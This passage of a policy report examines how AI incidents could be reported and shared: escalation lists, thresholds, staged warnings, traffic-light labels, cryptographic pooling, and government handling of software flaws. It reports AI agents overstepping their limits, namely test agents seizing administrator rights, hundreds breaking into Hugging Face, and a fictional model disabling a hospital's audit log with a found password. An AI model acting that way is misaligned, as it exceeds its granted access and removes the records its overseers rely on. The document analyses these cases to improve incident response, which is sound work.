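- The rules require confirmed harm even when the danger is obvious earlier. (Gomez and colleagues write that property damage would make a weight theft reportable under SB 53, but the statute mentions only death and bodily injury.)
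- They assess each incident separately and miss harm that accumulates.
- They use legal tests that a developer can't apply to its own data, such as whether an event infringed duties that protect fundamental rights.
- They look for an event with a beginning and an end, and so miss harm that continues at a low level among very large numbers of people.

### Events that always count

Gomez and colleagues took the idea of immediate escalation from public health. Before a revision in 2005, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only three diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO): cholera, plague and yellow fever. In late 2002 a new lung disease, later named SARS, began to spread in southern China. The regulations did not require countries to report it, and China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003.

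Under the revised regulations, a country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

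Gomez and colleagues argue that an event belongs on a list like this if there is little time to act, if severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and if no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Stolen model weights are a good example. The developer may notice the theft but can't see how the thief uses the copy.

"Loss of developer control" would be much harder to list than smallpox. A laboratory can test for smallpox, but an agent that opens one forbidden web page has, in a sense, already escaped its developer's control. A usable AI list would need events that an on-call engineer can recognise, such as an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it or entering another organisation's computers. OpenAI's agents had done the first by 5 July and did the second within days.

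The list would also need questions like the WHO's four, to catch events nobody has thought of. For the break-in, the answer to two of them would have been yes, because it was unusual and Hugging Face has users all over the world.

Reporting an event can hurt a country even when the rules are clear. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A government that expects foreign customers to abandon its AI companies if it reports an event may look for reasons why the event isn't on the list.

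### Counting users and adding up small incidents

The EU's financial resilience rules, known as DORA, cover computer failures at banks and other financial firms. They set numerical thresholds that a bank can check quickly, which include affecting more than 10% of a service's clients or more than 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, affecting two or more member states, and costing more than €100,000. A bank generally has to report an incident that disrupts a critical service and crosses two thresholds.

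AI laws have few reporting thresholds between vague wording and very high numbers. The AI Act does not say how a developer should measure "serious harm" to someone's health, and SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk are so high that most serious failures fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA's numerical thresholds would suit that kind of event, but they would not catch near misses. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI's agents had not yet affected any customers.

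DORA also requires banks to combine related incidents. If at least two incidents within six months have the same apparent cause and together cross the thresholds, the bank reports them as one major incident. Sidhu and colleagues raise the open question of whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, and this rule would help answer it. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a separate report for each agent would not be useful.

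But a bank adds up only its own incidents. Meta and Anthropic ran into the same fault in a test environment, and neither could have connected the two cases without hearing about the other's. Grouping incidents across companies requires someone who receives reports from all of them. Even then, company reports can miss some incidents. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

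Ongoing harm needs a different approach because it has no date from which to count a reporting deadline. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Some of them would have been ill anyway. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harm the way banks monitor fraud. Banks treat a certain level of loss as normal and raise an alarm only when it changes abnormally. If the share of users showing these signs rose to 0.1% in a month, the developer would have to report it. This can't work across companies yet, because they measure different things and publish only occasional snapshots.

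### A short warning, then the full account

The FMF warns that reports will be unreliable if companies must give conclusions before they finish investigating. OpenAI's month of silence towards Australia shows the danger of reporting too late. A two-stage rule can avoid both problems by first requiring only what the company already knows.

The oldest international rule of this kind followed the Chernobyl accident. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation before the Soviet Union had told anyone abroad about the accident. Five months later, countries agreed on a convention that requires a government to notify others at once if a release of radiation might cross a border and affect their safety, even if no harm has been proven. The first notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident, and the government sends further information as it learns more.

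NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also works in stages. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours, adding a first assessment of severity and any technical signs that others can search for.

Suppose OpenAI had followed this timetable after its investigators found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. By 6 July it would have sent a notice like this: "AI agents in a test gained administrator rights over a program that stores software packages. We have taken it offline. We do not know how far they got. If you run similar tests, check what your agents can reach." Such a notice takes an hour to write and reveals little about the model.

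The fuller notice would have been due on 8 July. OpenAI had restarted its tests the day before, so it would probably have described the problem as contained. The break-in would soon have shown that description to be wrong, but other developers could still have checked their own tests. And if the warning had reached Hugging Face, its staff would have had an obvious company to ask about the strange server name in their logs.

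An early notice can be useful even when it is wrong about the cause. Hugging Face's first announcement wrongly suggested misuse, but it still led OpenAI to get in touch. The sender of an early notice should therefore tell the victim what happened and when, and leave blame for later. The sender should also ask the victim to keep its logs, which many organisations delete after a few weeks.

False alarms are the main drawback of sending warnings quickly. Suppose a warning goes to 40 organisations and each spends two working days checking its systems, or 80 days in all. If a true warning saves them a total of 800 days of repairs, warnings are worth sending as long as more than one in ten is true. This assumes that people keep reading them, but after nine false alarms staff may ignore the tenth warning. The sender should therefore say how confident it is and send a first notice only for events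 on a short list.

How soon a report arrives also depends on when the deadline starts to run. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a link between the system and the harm, and within 15 days of learning about the incident at the latest. Without the 15-day limit, a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. DORA likewise requires a bank to report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of first learning about it at the latest. Neither limit helps while nobody has noticed the incident, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police that Hoefer describes.

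Corrections have to reach everyone who received the original warning. Thailand's ThaiCERT published Hugging Face's first account on the day OpenAI corrected it. If a warning passes from a company to California, then to Washington, then to Canberra, each office needs to record who received it, and each notice needs a number and a date so that the last reader can tell whether a newer one exists.

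## Can a report warn others without revealing trade secrets?

A first warning like the one OpenAI could have sent on 6 July contains too little explanation to reveal much. The fuller account that comes later is harder to share, because an explanation good enough to help other developers prevent the same failure may also help them build a better product. But some parts of a report help defenders far more than they help competitors.

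### An invented report, field by field

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model, the fictional Heron 3, with a few customers. A hospital group asks it to speed up its appointments database. The model finds an administrator's password in an old backup and uses it to switch off the log of who opens patients' files, because the log is slowing the database down. The log is off for nine hours before anyone notices.

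| Field | Full entry | Use to a defender | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron 3, built for long tasks | Customers can check whether they have it | A new model exists, and what it is for |
| Development stage | Customer trial, six weeks before release | How many people may be exposed | The launch date |
| Task | Speeding up a database, unattended for up to 12 hours | Which jobs to watch | How long the developer trusts the model to work alone |
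| Failure | Used a password it found to switch off a log that slowed its work | What to test for | What the model can do, and a hint of how the developer trained it |
| Affected customers | One hospital group, with nine hours of missing records | Essential to the hospital, little use to others | A customer to win over |
| Technical traces | Account name, times, commands, address of the model's server | What to search for in logs | How the developer sets up its agents |
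| Fix | Keep passwords out of backups and logs out of the agent's reach; retrain the model on 40,000 new examples | Anyone can fix their backups and logs today | A training method |

The developer can leave some of these entries out of the report without making anyone less safe. Other readers don't need to know which hospital was involved, and the launch date doesn't help anyone defend a database. The developer can also share only part of the fix, since a hospital can remove the passwords from its backups without knowing how the developer retrained the model.

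The description of the failure is much harder to leave out of the report. To test for the same problem, another developer needs to know that the model switched off the log because the log was slow. A rival could infer from this that the model's developer rewards its models for finishing quickly, and that Heron 3 can plan several steps towards that goal on its own.

Official forms differ in how much of this they include. Sidhu and colleagues compared three templates. The European Commission's covers the exact product, including its serial number and software version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would add the developer's technical documentation. The OECD's focuses on how people were using the system, how independently it worked and whether several AI systems interacted. Disclosing the version number of a model already on sale does the developer almost no harm, because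 customers know it. But even the name Heron 3 reveals that a new model exists.

### What each reader gets

The developer could send the hospital this:

> Your access log was off from 21:10 on 3 March to 06:15 on 4 March because our model disabled it through the account "db-admin2", using a password from a 2023 backup. Please change the password and keep every other log from that night. We attach all the commands the model ran on your systems.

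A closed group of developers could get this:

> We asked an agent to speed up a database. It searched old backups for passwords and used one to switch off an audit log that was slowing the database down. When we repeated the task 200 times, the agent did this six times. Check whether your agents can read backups or change logging settings.

And the public could get this:

> AI agents that manage databases may use passwords they find in old backups. Take passwords out of backups, and store access logs where the agent cannot change them.

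The hospital gets the most detail, but nearly all of it is about the hospital's own systems, so the developer gives away little. The public notice reveals almost no trade secrets and can go to any country. It will disappoint researchers because it doesn't show whether this happened once or a thousand times, or whether somebody told the agent to do it.

The group's version is the one the developer's lawyers would argue about. It leaves out the model, the customer, the launch date and the retraining, but keeps the reason the agent switched off logging. A cautious lawyer would cut the words "that was slowing it down". Rivals might then test for agents that switch off logs to hide something, and miss agents that do it to work faster.

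### Labels, and promises about use

Computer security teams mark messages like these with FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, which defines four labels and a stricter form of one of them.

| Label | Who may read the message | Possible use for the Heron 3 incident |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | A call about the unreleased model itself |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The closed group's version |
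| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | The hospital's version |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A list of signs for security teams to search for |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The public notice |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must ask the sender, much as under originator control. A national security team that receives an AMBER message may pass it to the organisations it serves, if they need it. According to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), the team should then mark it AMBER+STRICT, so that it stays within those organisations.

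The definitions don't fit AI well. "Clients" are people or organisations that get cybersecurity services from the recipient. A business that rents a model from a developer is not a client in this sense, so it is unclear whether a developer that received an AMBER warning could pass it on to such businesses.

The hospital group might also have trouble if it outsources its security. CISA tells organisations not to show AMBER messages to an outside security firm without permission, so the people who have to act on the warning couldn't read it until the developer agreed. The developer can avoid this by adding a sentence that names who else may see the message. CISA supplies sample wording, with an optional word that limits sharing to domestic companies.

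The protocol is not legally binding and does not override freedom of information laws, so a public agency might have to release an AMBER report to a journalist who requests it. Security teams mostly respect the labels anyway, and the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) describes them as accepted around the world. A sharing group can also write the labels into its membership terms. FS-ISAC, the banks' information-sharing centre, has put them in its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*.

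The labels cover only who may read a message, as APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018) points out. A rival could obey an AMBER+STRICT label and still hand the report to the team building its next model. FIRST's companion standard, the *Information Exchange Policy (IEP)*, lets a sender also state how recipients must store the information, what they may do with it and what licensing terms apply. FIRST's *IEP Framework v2.0* gives commercial competition as one reason senders need to spell out permitted uses. The Frontier Model Forum sets similar limits by contract, through a list of permitted purposes.

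But the sender can't see what happens inside a rival's offices. Limiting who reads the report is more practical. Companies that plan to merge often show each other's sensitive figures only to a "clean team", whose members have no say over prices or products. An AI developer could likewise keep incident reports among security staff who don't train models. That would be awkward in the case of Heron 3, because the people who train models are probably the ones who can best explain why one switched off a log.

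### Taking the name off

An intermediary can hide who sent a report, as NASA does for pilots. Wei and Heim treat confidential and anonymous reporting as separate options that differ in who can learn the sender's identity. A new kind of failure probably calls for confidential reporting, in which the intermediary knows the sender, because someone will have to ask the sender questions.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, calls anonymising and pooling incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem" and predicts that much of the data will be less sensitive than reports of cyberattacks. Developers and the businesses that use AI have detailed logs of their own failures but know little about anyone else's, so the paper proposes that insurers combine these logs.

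That optimism is reasonable for the many businesses that use AI, but much less so for the few companies that build the most advanced models. Suppose a group has six members and one of them sends an anonymous report about Heron 3. Each of the others starts with five suspects. If the report mentions an unreleased model and two of the suspects have just launched theirs, three remain. If it also mentions hospitals and only one of those three has been selling to them, the others can identify the sender. The intermediary can remove these clues, but some of them also help defenders know where to look.

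An anonymous report can also become identifiable later. If an intermediary had passed on an unsigned warning about Artifactory in early July 2026, every recipient could have traced it to OpenAI once the company publicly named the software on 28 July. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data even after its owners had replaced names with codes or combined records. An intermediary could release reports in monthly batches to obscure the dates, but some warnings would then arrive weeks late.

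### Matching known signs

Companies can sometimes compare a specific detail without anyone having to read a report. By 20 July, Hugging Face had the name of a server it didn't recognise, and OpenAI had a list of its own servers. They only had to check whether the name was on that list.

The simplest way is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the text. Hugging Face could have published the hash of the server's name, and each developer could have compared it with the hashes of its own servers' names.

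An attacker can uncover a hashed internet address or server name by guessing values and comparing their hashes. There are about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, and one good graphics card can hash all of them in seconds, so anyone who sees the hash of an IPv4 address can find the address. Server names are harder to guess, but companies tend to choose them by a pattern, and an attacker who knows the pattern can try every name that fits.

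Private set intersection is a better method. It finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) applied it to attacks on computer networks. One party learns which entries match, and the other learns only the length of the first party's list. In a stricter version, the first party learns how many entries match but not which ones.

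In one common method, each party turns an entry into a number, raises it to a power that only that party knows, and keeps the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. Suppose the prime is 23, the server's name becomes 5, OpenAI's secret power is 3 and Hugging Face's is 7.

1. OpenAI calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and sends 10 to Hugging Face.
2. Hugging Face raises 10 to its own power, 7, and gets a remainder of 14.
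3. Hugging Face also raises its own 5 to the power of 7, gets a remainder of 17, and sends 17 to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI raises 17 to the power of 3, gets a remainder of 14, and sends that back.

The two results agree because the order of the powers makes no difference, so Hugging Face knows it has found a match. Real systems use much larger numbers so that nobody can work out the secret powers. Neither party can test guesses on its own computer without the other's power.

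Hugging Face could have done this with each large developer in turn and found the right one without telling the others which server it was looking for. There are also versions for larger groups. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) is about one that reveals an entry only if enough participants have it.

A participant can still cheat by filling its list with guesses, so its partners should refuse suspiciously long lists. Entries also have to match exactly. If OpenAI had left the server off its list, Hugging Face would have found no match and might have ruled out the right company. The method can find only things that both sides already know to write down, and before Heron 3, nobody's list included switching off a log because it was slow.

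### Adding up incidents in secret

A group may want only a total, such as how often agents have used passwords that nobody gave them. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another.

Three hypothetical firms, A, B and C, have had 4, 7 and 2 incidents. They agree to work modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each firm splits its count into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its count. Firm A's shares, for example, add up to 104, which becomes 4.

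| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 31 | 58 | 15 | 4 |
| Firm B | 62 | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| Firm C | 9 | 44 | 49 | 2 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 2 | 22 | 89 | 13 |

Each firm keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the others. A receives 62 from B and 9 from C, adds its own 31, and announces the last two digits of the sum, 2. B and C do the same and announce 22 and 89. The three announcements add up to 113, and the last two digits, 13, are the true total. A can't work out B's count from the 62, because B was just as likely to send 62 whether it had no incidents or fifty.

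Sharing only the combined number of incidents doesn't hide each firm's count if there are just two firms. If A has had 4 incidents and the total is 11, B must have had 7. With three firms and a total of 13, A learns only that B and C had 9 between them, but if B tells A its count, A can work out C's. Better encryption can't prevent this, because A needs only the total and the counts it already knows. Totals can also reveal a new firm's count. If a fourth firm joins and the group recalculates the total for the same year, the increase is the new firm's count.

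Serious incidents at any one AI developer are probably rare. If a group of six developers counts one incident in March and newspapers have already described one at a member company, everyone knows that the other five reported none.

### What MIT learned from pooling losses

Researchers at MIT have tried this kind of computation on data about real losses from cyberattacks. Their system, SCRAM, adds up encrypted data without decrypting it, and the participants then use their own keys to unlock the result. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies had often refused to give such data to a trusted third party because it might leak the data or be hacked.

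*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presented the system and its first trial. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven large companies contributed 50 incidents, although *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues) gives the number as six companies. The researchers compared the incidents with a standard list of nearly 200 security measures to see which failures had cost the most. Three kinds of failure each cost more than $1 million in total: failures to stop malicious software, block unauthorised ports (the numbered channels through which computers communicate) and manage logs. Every company said it had blocked unauthorised ports, but attacks through those ports were still among the most expensive, so some of the companies' defences were weaker than they had reported.

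The later trial by Reynolds and colleagues involved 25 large American firms from one industry, with combined revenue of more than $23 billion. Each firm rated 22 of its defences and entered every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that cost more than $5,000, along with the defences that failed. Only three firms reported any incidents. They reported four in total, with combined losses of $580,000. That comes to 0.064 incidents per firm per year at an average cost of $145,000, or an expected annual loss of $9,280 per firm. The firms attributed $325,000 of the losses to poor evaluation of employees' skills. Each participant also got a spreadsheet to compare itself privately with the average.

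Reynolds and colleagues conclude that firms with the weakest defences gain the most by improving them. This may well be true, but their data provide little evidence for it. They couldn't observe the defences of the firms that had losses, so they assumed that the firm with the largest loss had defences 30% below average and fitted a curve through three points.

The totals also revealed more than a participant might expect. They showed that two firms had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000 and the third between $5,000 and $50,000. A firm that had lost $100,000 could therefore work out that another had lost between $430,000 and $475,000, and that poor evaluation of employees' skills accounted for at least $175,000 of that loss. It might not know which of 25 firms this was, but it could probably guess if the group were six AI developers.

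In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty showed mathematically that the system's totals can reveal sensitive information about individual participants. The usual remedy is to add random errors. Suppose each firm tosses a coin before it answers whether it had a serious incident. If the coin lands heads, the firm tells the truth. If it lands tails, the firm tosses again and answers "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that a firm had an incident, but a statistician can correct the total for the coin tosses. With 1,000 firms, the corrected total is typically off by about 27, or less than 3% of the group. With six firms, it is off by about two, which makes it nearly useless. Magrefty found existing remedies inadequate for small groups and proposed two that should lose less accuracy. One converts numbers into yes-or-no questions before randomising the answers,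 and the other groups similar values together and reports only summaries.

A larger trial suits the method better. In *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, Baral, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) collected data from 83 municipalities on their defences, incidents and losses, and used the results to forecast annual losses and suggest first steps for governments, such as security education and incident planning. Towns don't compete for customers as AI developers do, and one town's losses are much harder to pick out among 83 than in a smaller group.

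There seems to be no public example of anyone using these methods on AI incidents in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues still listed privacy-preserving incident sharing as work to be done. Hospitals would be a better place to start than developers. A few hundred of them in several countries could count how often AI systems invent a drug dose or lose a record, without any hospital revealing its own number. The totals would show which problems deserve attention first. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, Hogan, Luther and colleagues wanted to help organisations choose which software updates to install first in much the same way, because risk estimates improve with more data.

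### Where the developer still has to trust its rivals

Because the entries are encrypted, nobody can tell if a firm submits a false number. If firm A enters 0 instead of 4, the total is 9 instead of 13. SCRAM checks each file before accepting it, but Reynolds and colleagues acknowledge that firms report their own data and that researchers can't inspect individual entries. The 25 firms were surprised at how small the losses were. Several suggested that only well-defended firms had joined, which is plausible, but the total would also be low if firms had left out embarrassing incidents.

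More cryptography would help a little. For example, a firm can prove that its encrypted count lies between 0 and 50, but not that the count is correct. Reynolds and colleagues suggest collecting some data automatically, which would reduce overly optimistic answers, although someone at the firm would still decide what counts as an incident. An auditor could compare a few firms' entries with their logs, but those firms would have to show the auditor the data the scheme was meant to keep private.

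Companies also need some trust before they will join. Many that MIT approached wanted to see the first results before they contributed, even though nobody else would have seen their data, according to Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020). Gekker and colleagues think a sharing body will keep its members only if it has clear governance, makes decisions openly and shows that taking part is worthwhile.

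The tools help least with the most valuable part of the Heron 3 report, which is the explanation of what the agents did. Developers can count how often agents switch off logs, or match the accounts agents use, only after somebody has explained that agents do this. The developer has to write that explanation, and engineers at rival companies have to read it.

Delaying part of the report may protect the developer better than cryptography would. Heron 3 goes on sale in six weeks, and much of what the report reveals about it will be public by then. The developer could send the advice about backups and logs at once, and wait until after the launch to explain why the model switched off the log. Other developers wouldn't know the reason for six weeks, but they could check their backups on the first day.

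## Can governments be trusted with flaws that are not yet fixed?

For decades, people who find flaws in software have told the maker at once and the public later. Governments complicate this arrangement. A government that hears early about a flaw in hospital software can protect its own hospitals, but its spies can also use the flaw to break into another country's hospital systems, or its officials can leak the details to someone who will.

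### How a finder and a maker handle a flaw

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually works like this:

1. The finder privately sends the maker a description of the flaw, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it and starts on a fix.
3. They agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything. Ninety days is a common limit, and the finder may publish sooner if attackers start using the flaw.
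4. The maker releases the fix with a notice telling customers what to install.
5. The finder publishes an account of the flaw and takes the credit.

Without the deadline, a company could leave a reported flaw unfixed for years. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT at Carnegie Mellon contacts all of them and tries to get them to publish on the same day. This is difficult because the slowest company wants more time, and the first company to release a fix reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the new version with the old one.

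No government needs to know about an unfixed flaw, and each one the maker tells adds a risk. If a maker tells 27 governments and each has a 1% chance of leaking the details before the fix is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%. A government can also use the flaw without leaking it, and the maker would probably never find out. Separating defenders from spies is hard in practice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

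How much a government gains from early notice of a flaw depends on what it can do before the fix arrives. A few days' warning is valuable if hospitals, for example, can switch off the faulty feature, but if they can only wait, the government has to keep a dangerous secret for little benefit.

### No treaty requires governments to disclose flaws

No treaty obliges states to disclose the vulnerabilities they know about. The nearest thing to a worldwide commitment is a norm that a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on in 2015, which says that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. The norm is voluntary, and a government can encourage others to report flaws while keeping its own discoveries secret. It also provides little guidance on unfixed flaws, which often have no remedy to share.

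The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls, once made it harder to disclose software flaws. Its members include the United States and Russia but not China, and each applies the controls through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added controls on "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. But the wording also covered technical knowledge, so a researcher who explained to a foreign company how to exploit a flaw in its product might have needed an export licence. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

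In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The exemption doesn't require anyone to disclose a flaw, and it applies only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw, handling the incident or coordinating that work. A Canadian researcher can therefore explain a flaw to the German company that made the product, but the exemption wouldn't cover selling the same explanation to a spy agency.

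### Europe's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has legally required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable in its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
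|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live by 14 September. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade on 4 November. So the reporting duty is in force in December 2026, although most of the Act's other requirements don't apply until December 2027.

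A manufacturer reports to ENISA and to the national security team of the country where it has its main EU base. The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) requires that team to forward the report without delay to its counterparts wherever the manufacturer sells the product, which could be every member state for a popular program.

The Act reduces the danger by covering only flaws that at least one attacker already knows. Other spies and criminals may not know them, though, so reports of unfixed flaws are still worth stealing. Article 16 calls for strict security and need-to-know sharing while no fix exists. It does not ban governments from using the reports in their own hacking operations, although dozens of security specialists asked for such a ban in 2023.

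The first national team may delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, labels such as the Traffic Light Protocol can't solve the problem, and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or guidance for users within 72 hours.
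- The report contains enough detail for somebody to build an attack from it.
- The team can tell the others enough to protect themselves without sending the full report.
- The team learned of the flaw while mediating a coordinated disclosure, and those involved haven't yet agreed to release it.

It can also hold a report back from a particular country's team if hackers have recently got into that team's systems or if the team lacks the means to keep secrets. The Commission gives outdated software and a serious shortage of resources as examples. Both conditions concern only competence, so they do not obviously cover a team that keeps its files secure but hands them to its own government's hackers.

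A team that delays forwarding the report must tell ENISA why, and when it expects to send it. In rarer cases ENISA itself gets only an outline, such as when the manufacturer indicates that spreading the details would harm the "essential interests" of the member state. ENISA can then recommend that the team release the full report, but Article 16 gives it no power to require this.

Three months of operation is too short to show whether the system prevents attacks or leaks. In *Get Ready*, a law firm's briefing, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) expect it to increase the pressure on companies to tell their customers and other governments about flaws. An American agency will be unhappy if many European governments hear about a flaw in an American product before it does.

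### China's two-day rule

China requires much more. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the main study of the subject, three government bodies published the country's reporting rule in July 2021. It took effect that September. Makers of network products must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, even if nobody has exploited them. People may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore tell an American company about a flaw in its product, but can't bring in a foreign coordinator to contact the other companies affected.

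*The Strategist's How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities (2022)* describes the rule as covering any flaw found in China, while an Atlantic Council study of Chinese researchers describes a duty on Chinese product makers. The ministry has expected large companies to comply. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that millions of systems use, to the American foundation that maintains it. A month later the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

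Cary told The Record that intelligence and military institutions take part in the databases that hold China's reported flaws. He compared the arrangement to making American companies report flaws to CISA, then telling the CIA and the NSA to work with CISA on the database. His account is good evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports, but it is harder to establish whether they use them in attacks.

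The usual evidence is a Microsoft report of November 2022, which linked an increase in Chinese groups' use of zero-days (flaws the maker hasn't yet fixed) to China's new disclosure rule. Microsoft called the connection only likely. The increase could also have come from the groups having more money or from Microsoft getting better at catching them. An earlier article, The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, was more cautious than much of the commentary at the time, although it too said the rule left room for opportunistic attacks.

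In leaked chat logs, employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest (Insurance Journal, 2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The United States later charged several i-Soon employees over cyberattacks, and China rejects the allegations. The logs suggest that people in the business expected the police to have unfixed flaws to hand out, but they don't show what happens to reports that companies file with the industry ministry. China's foreign ministry says the reporting rule is meant to prevent leaks.

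### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can update their own products. About 100 companies around the world belong to this programme, MAPP, and some get up to five days' notice, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). In the clearest case of a leak, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, in 2012 for disclosing code that showed how to exploit a flaw. TecnetOne, a security vendor, mentions suspicions of another leak during the 2021 attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email software, but offers little evidence for them.

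The case that changed the programme began in May 2025, when a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a contest in Berlin. Microsoft released its first fix on 8 July. Attacks had started the day before, hours after some MAPP members received details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. The attackers got into more than 400 systems, and Microsoft blamed two groups linked to China for many of the attacks.

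The timing is suspicious, and it means the first attackers could not have worked backwards from the public fix, but it doesn't identify a leaker. The attackers might have found the flaw themselves or learned about it from somebody at the contest. ProPublica reported another possible source, a team of Microsoft engineers in China who had maintained SharePoint for years and had recently fixed bugs in the affected version. Microsoft said an American engineer supervised them. None of these accounts shows that the engineers, or any MAPP member, gave the flaw to the attackers.

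Without waiting for proof, Microsoft in July 2025 limited early notice of flaws for programme members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. They now get a general written description when the fix comes out, instead of sample attack code, according to Windows Central. Customers who rely on those companies' products lose the benefit of early notice.

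Microsoft's test is sensible because it is based on the law a partner has to obey, which binds even an honest partner. Read literally, though, the description now fits the EU as well. The difference is that European law requires manufacturers to report flaws in their own products, and only once attackers are using them.

### Flaws that Washington keeps

The US government doesn't generally require companies to report flaws in their products to it, but its agencies find many flaws themselves or buy information about them. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from agencies that defend networks and agencies that break into them discuss whether to tell the product's maker about a flaw. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence. Agreements with foreign partners can restrict the decision. If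 an ally shares a flaw on condition that it stays secret, officials may have to leave American companies exposed to it.

The US government disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. It didn't say how many it kept. Because 39 could be nearly all the zero-days it had or a small fraction of them, we can't use the figure to judge how often the process favours defence.

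The best-documented harm from a software flaw that a government kept secret involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had taken from the agency. One exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

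The NSA kept a flaw secret and then lost control of it, which is not unusual. A foreign company deciding whether to warn Washington, Beijing or Brussels about a flaw has as much reason to ask how securely the information will be stored as how it will be used.

### AI shortens the embargo

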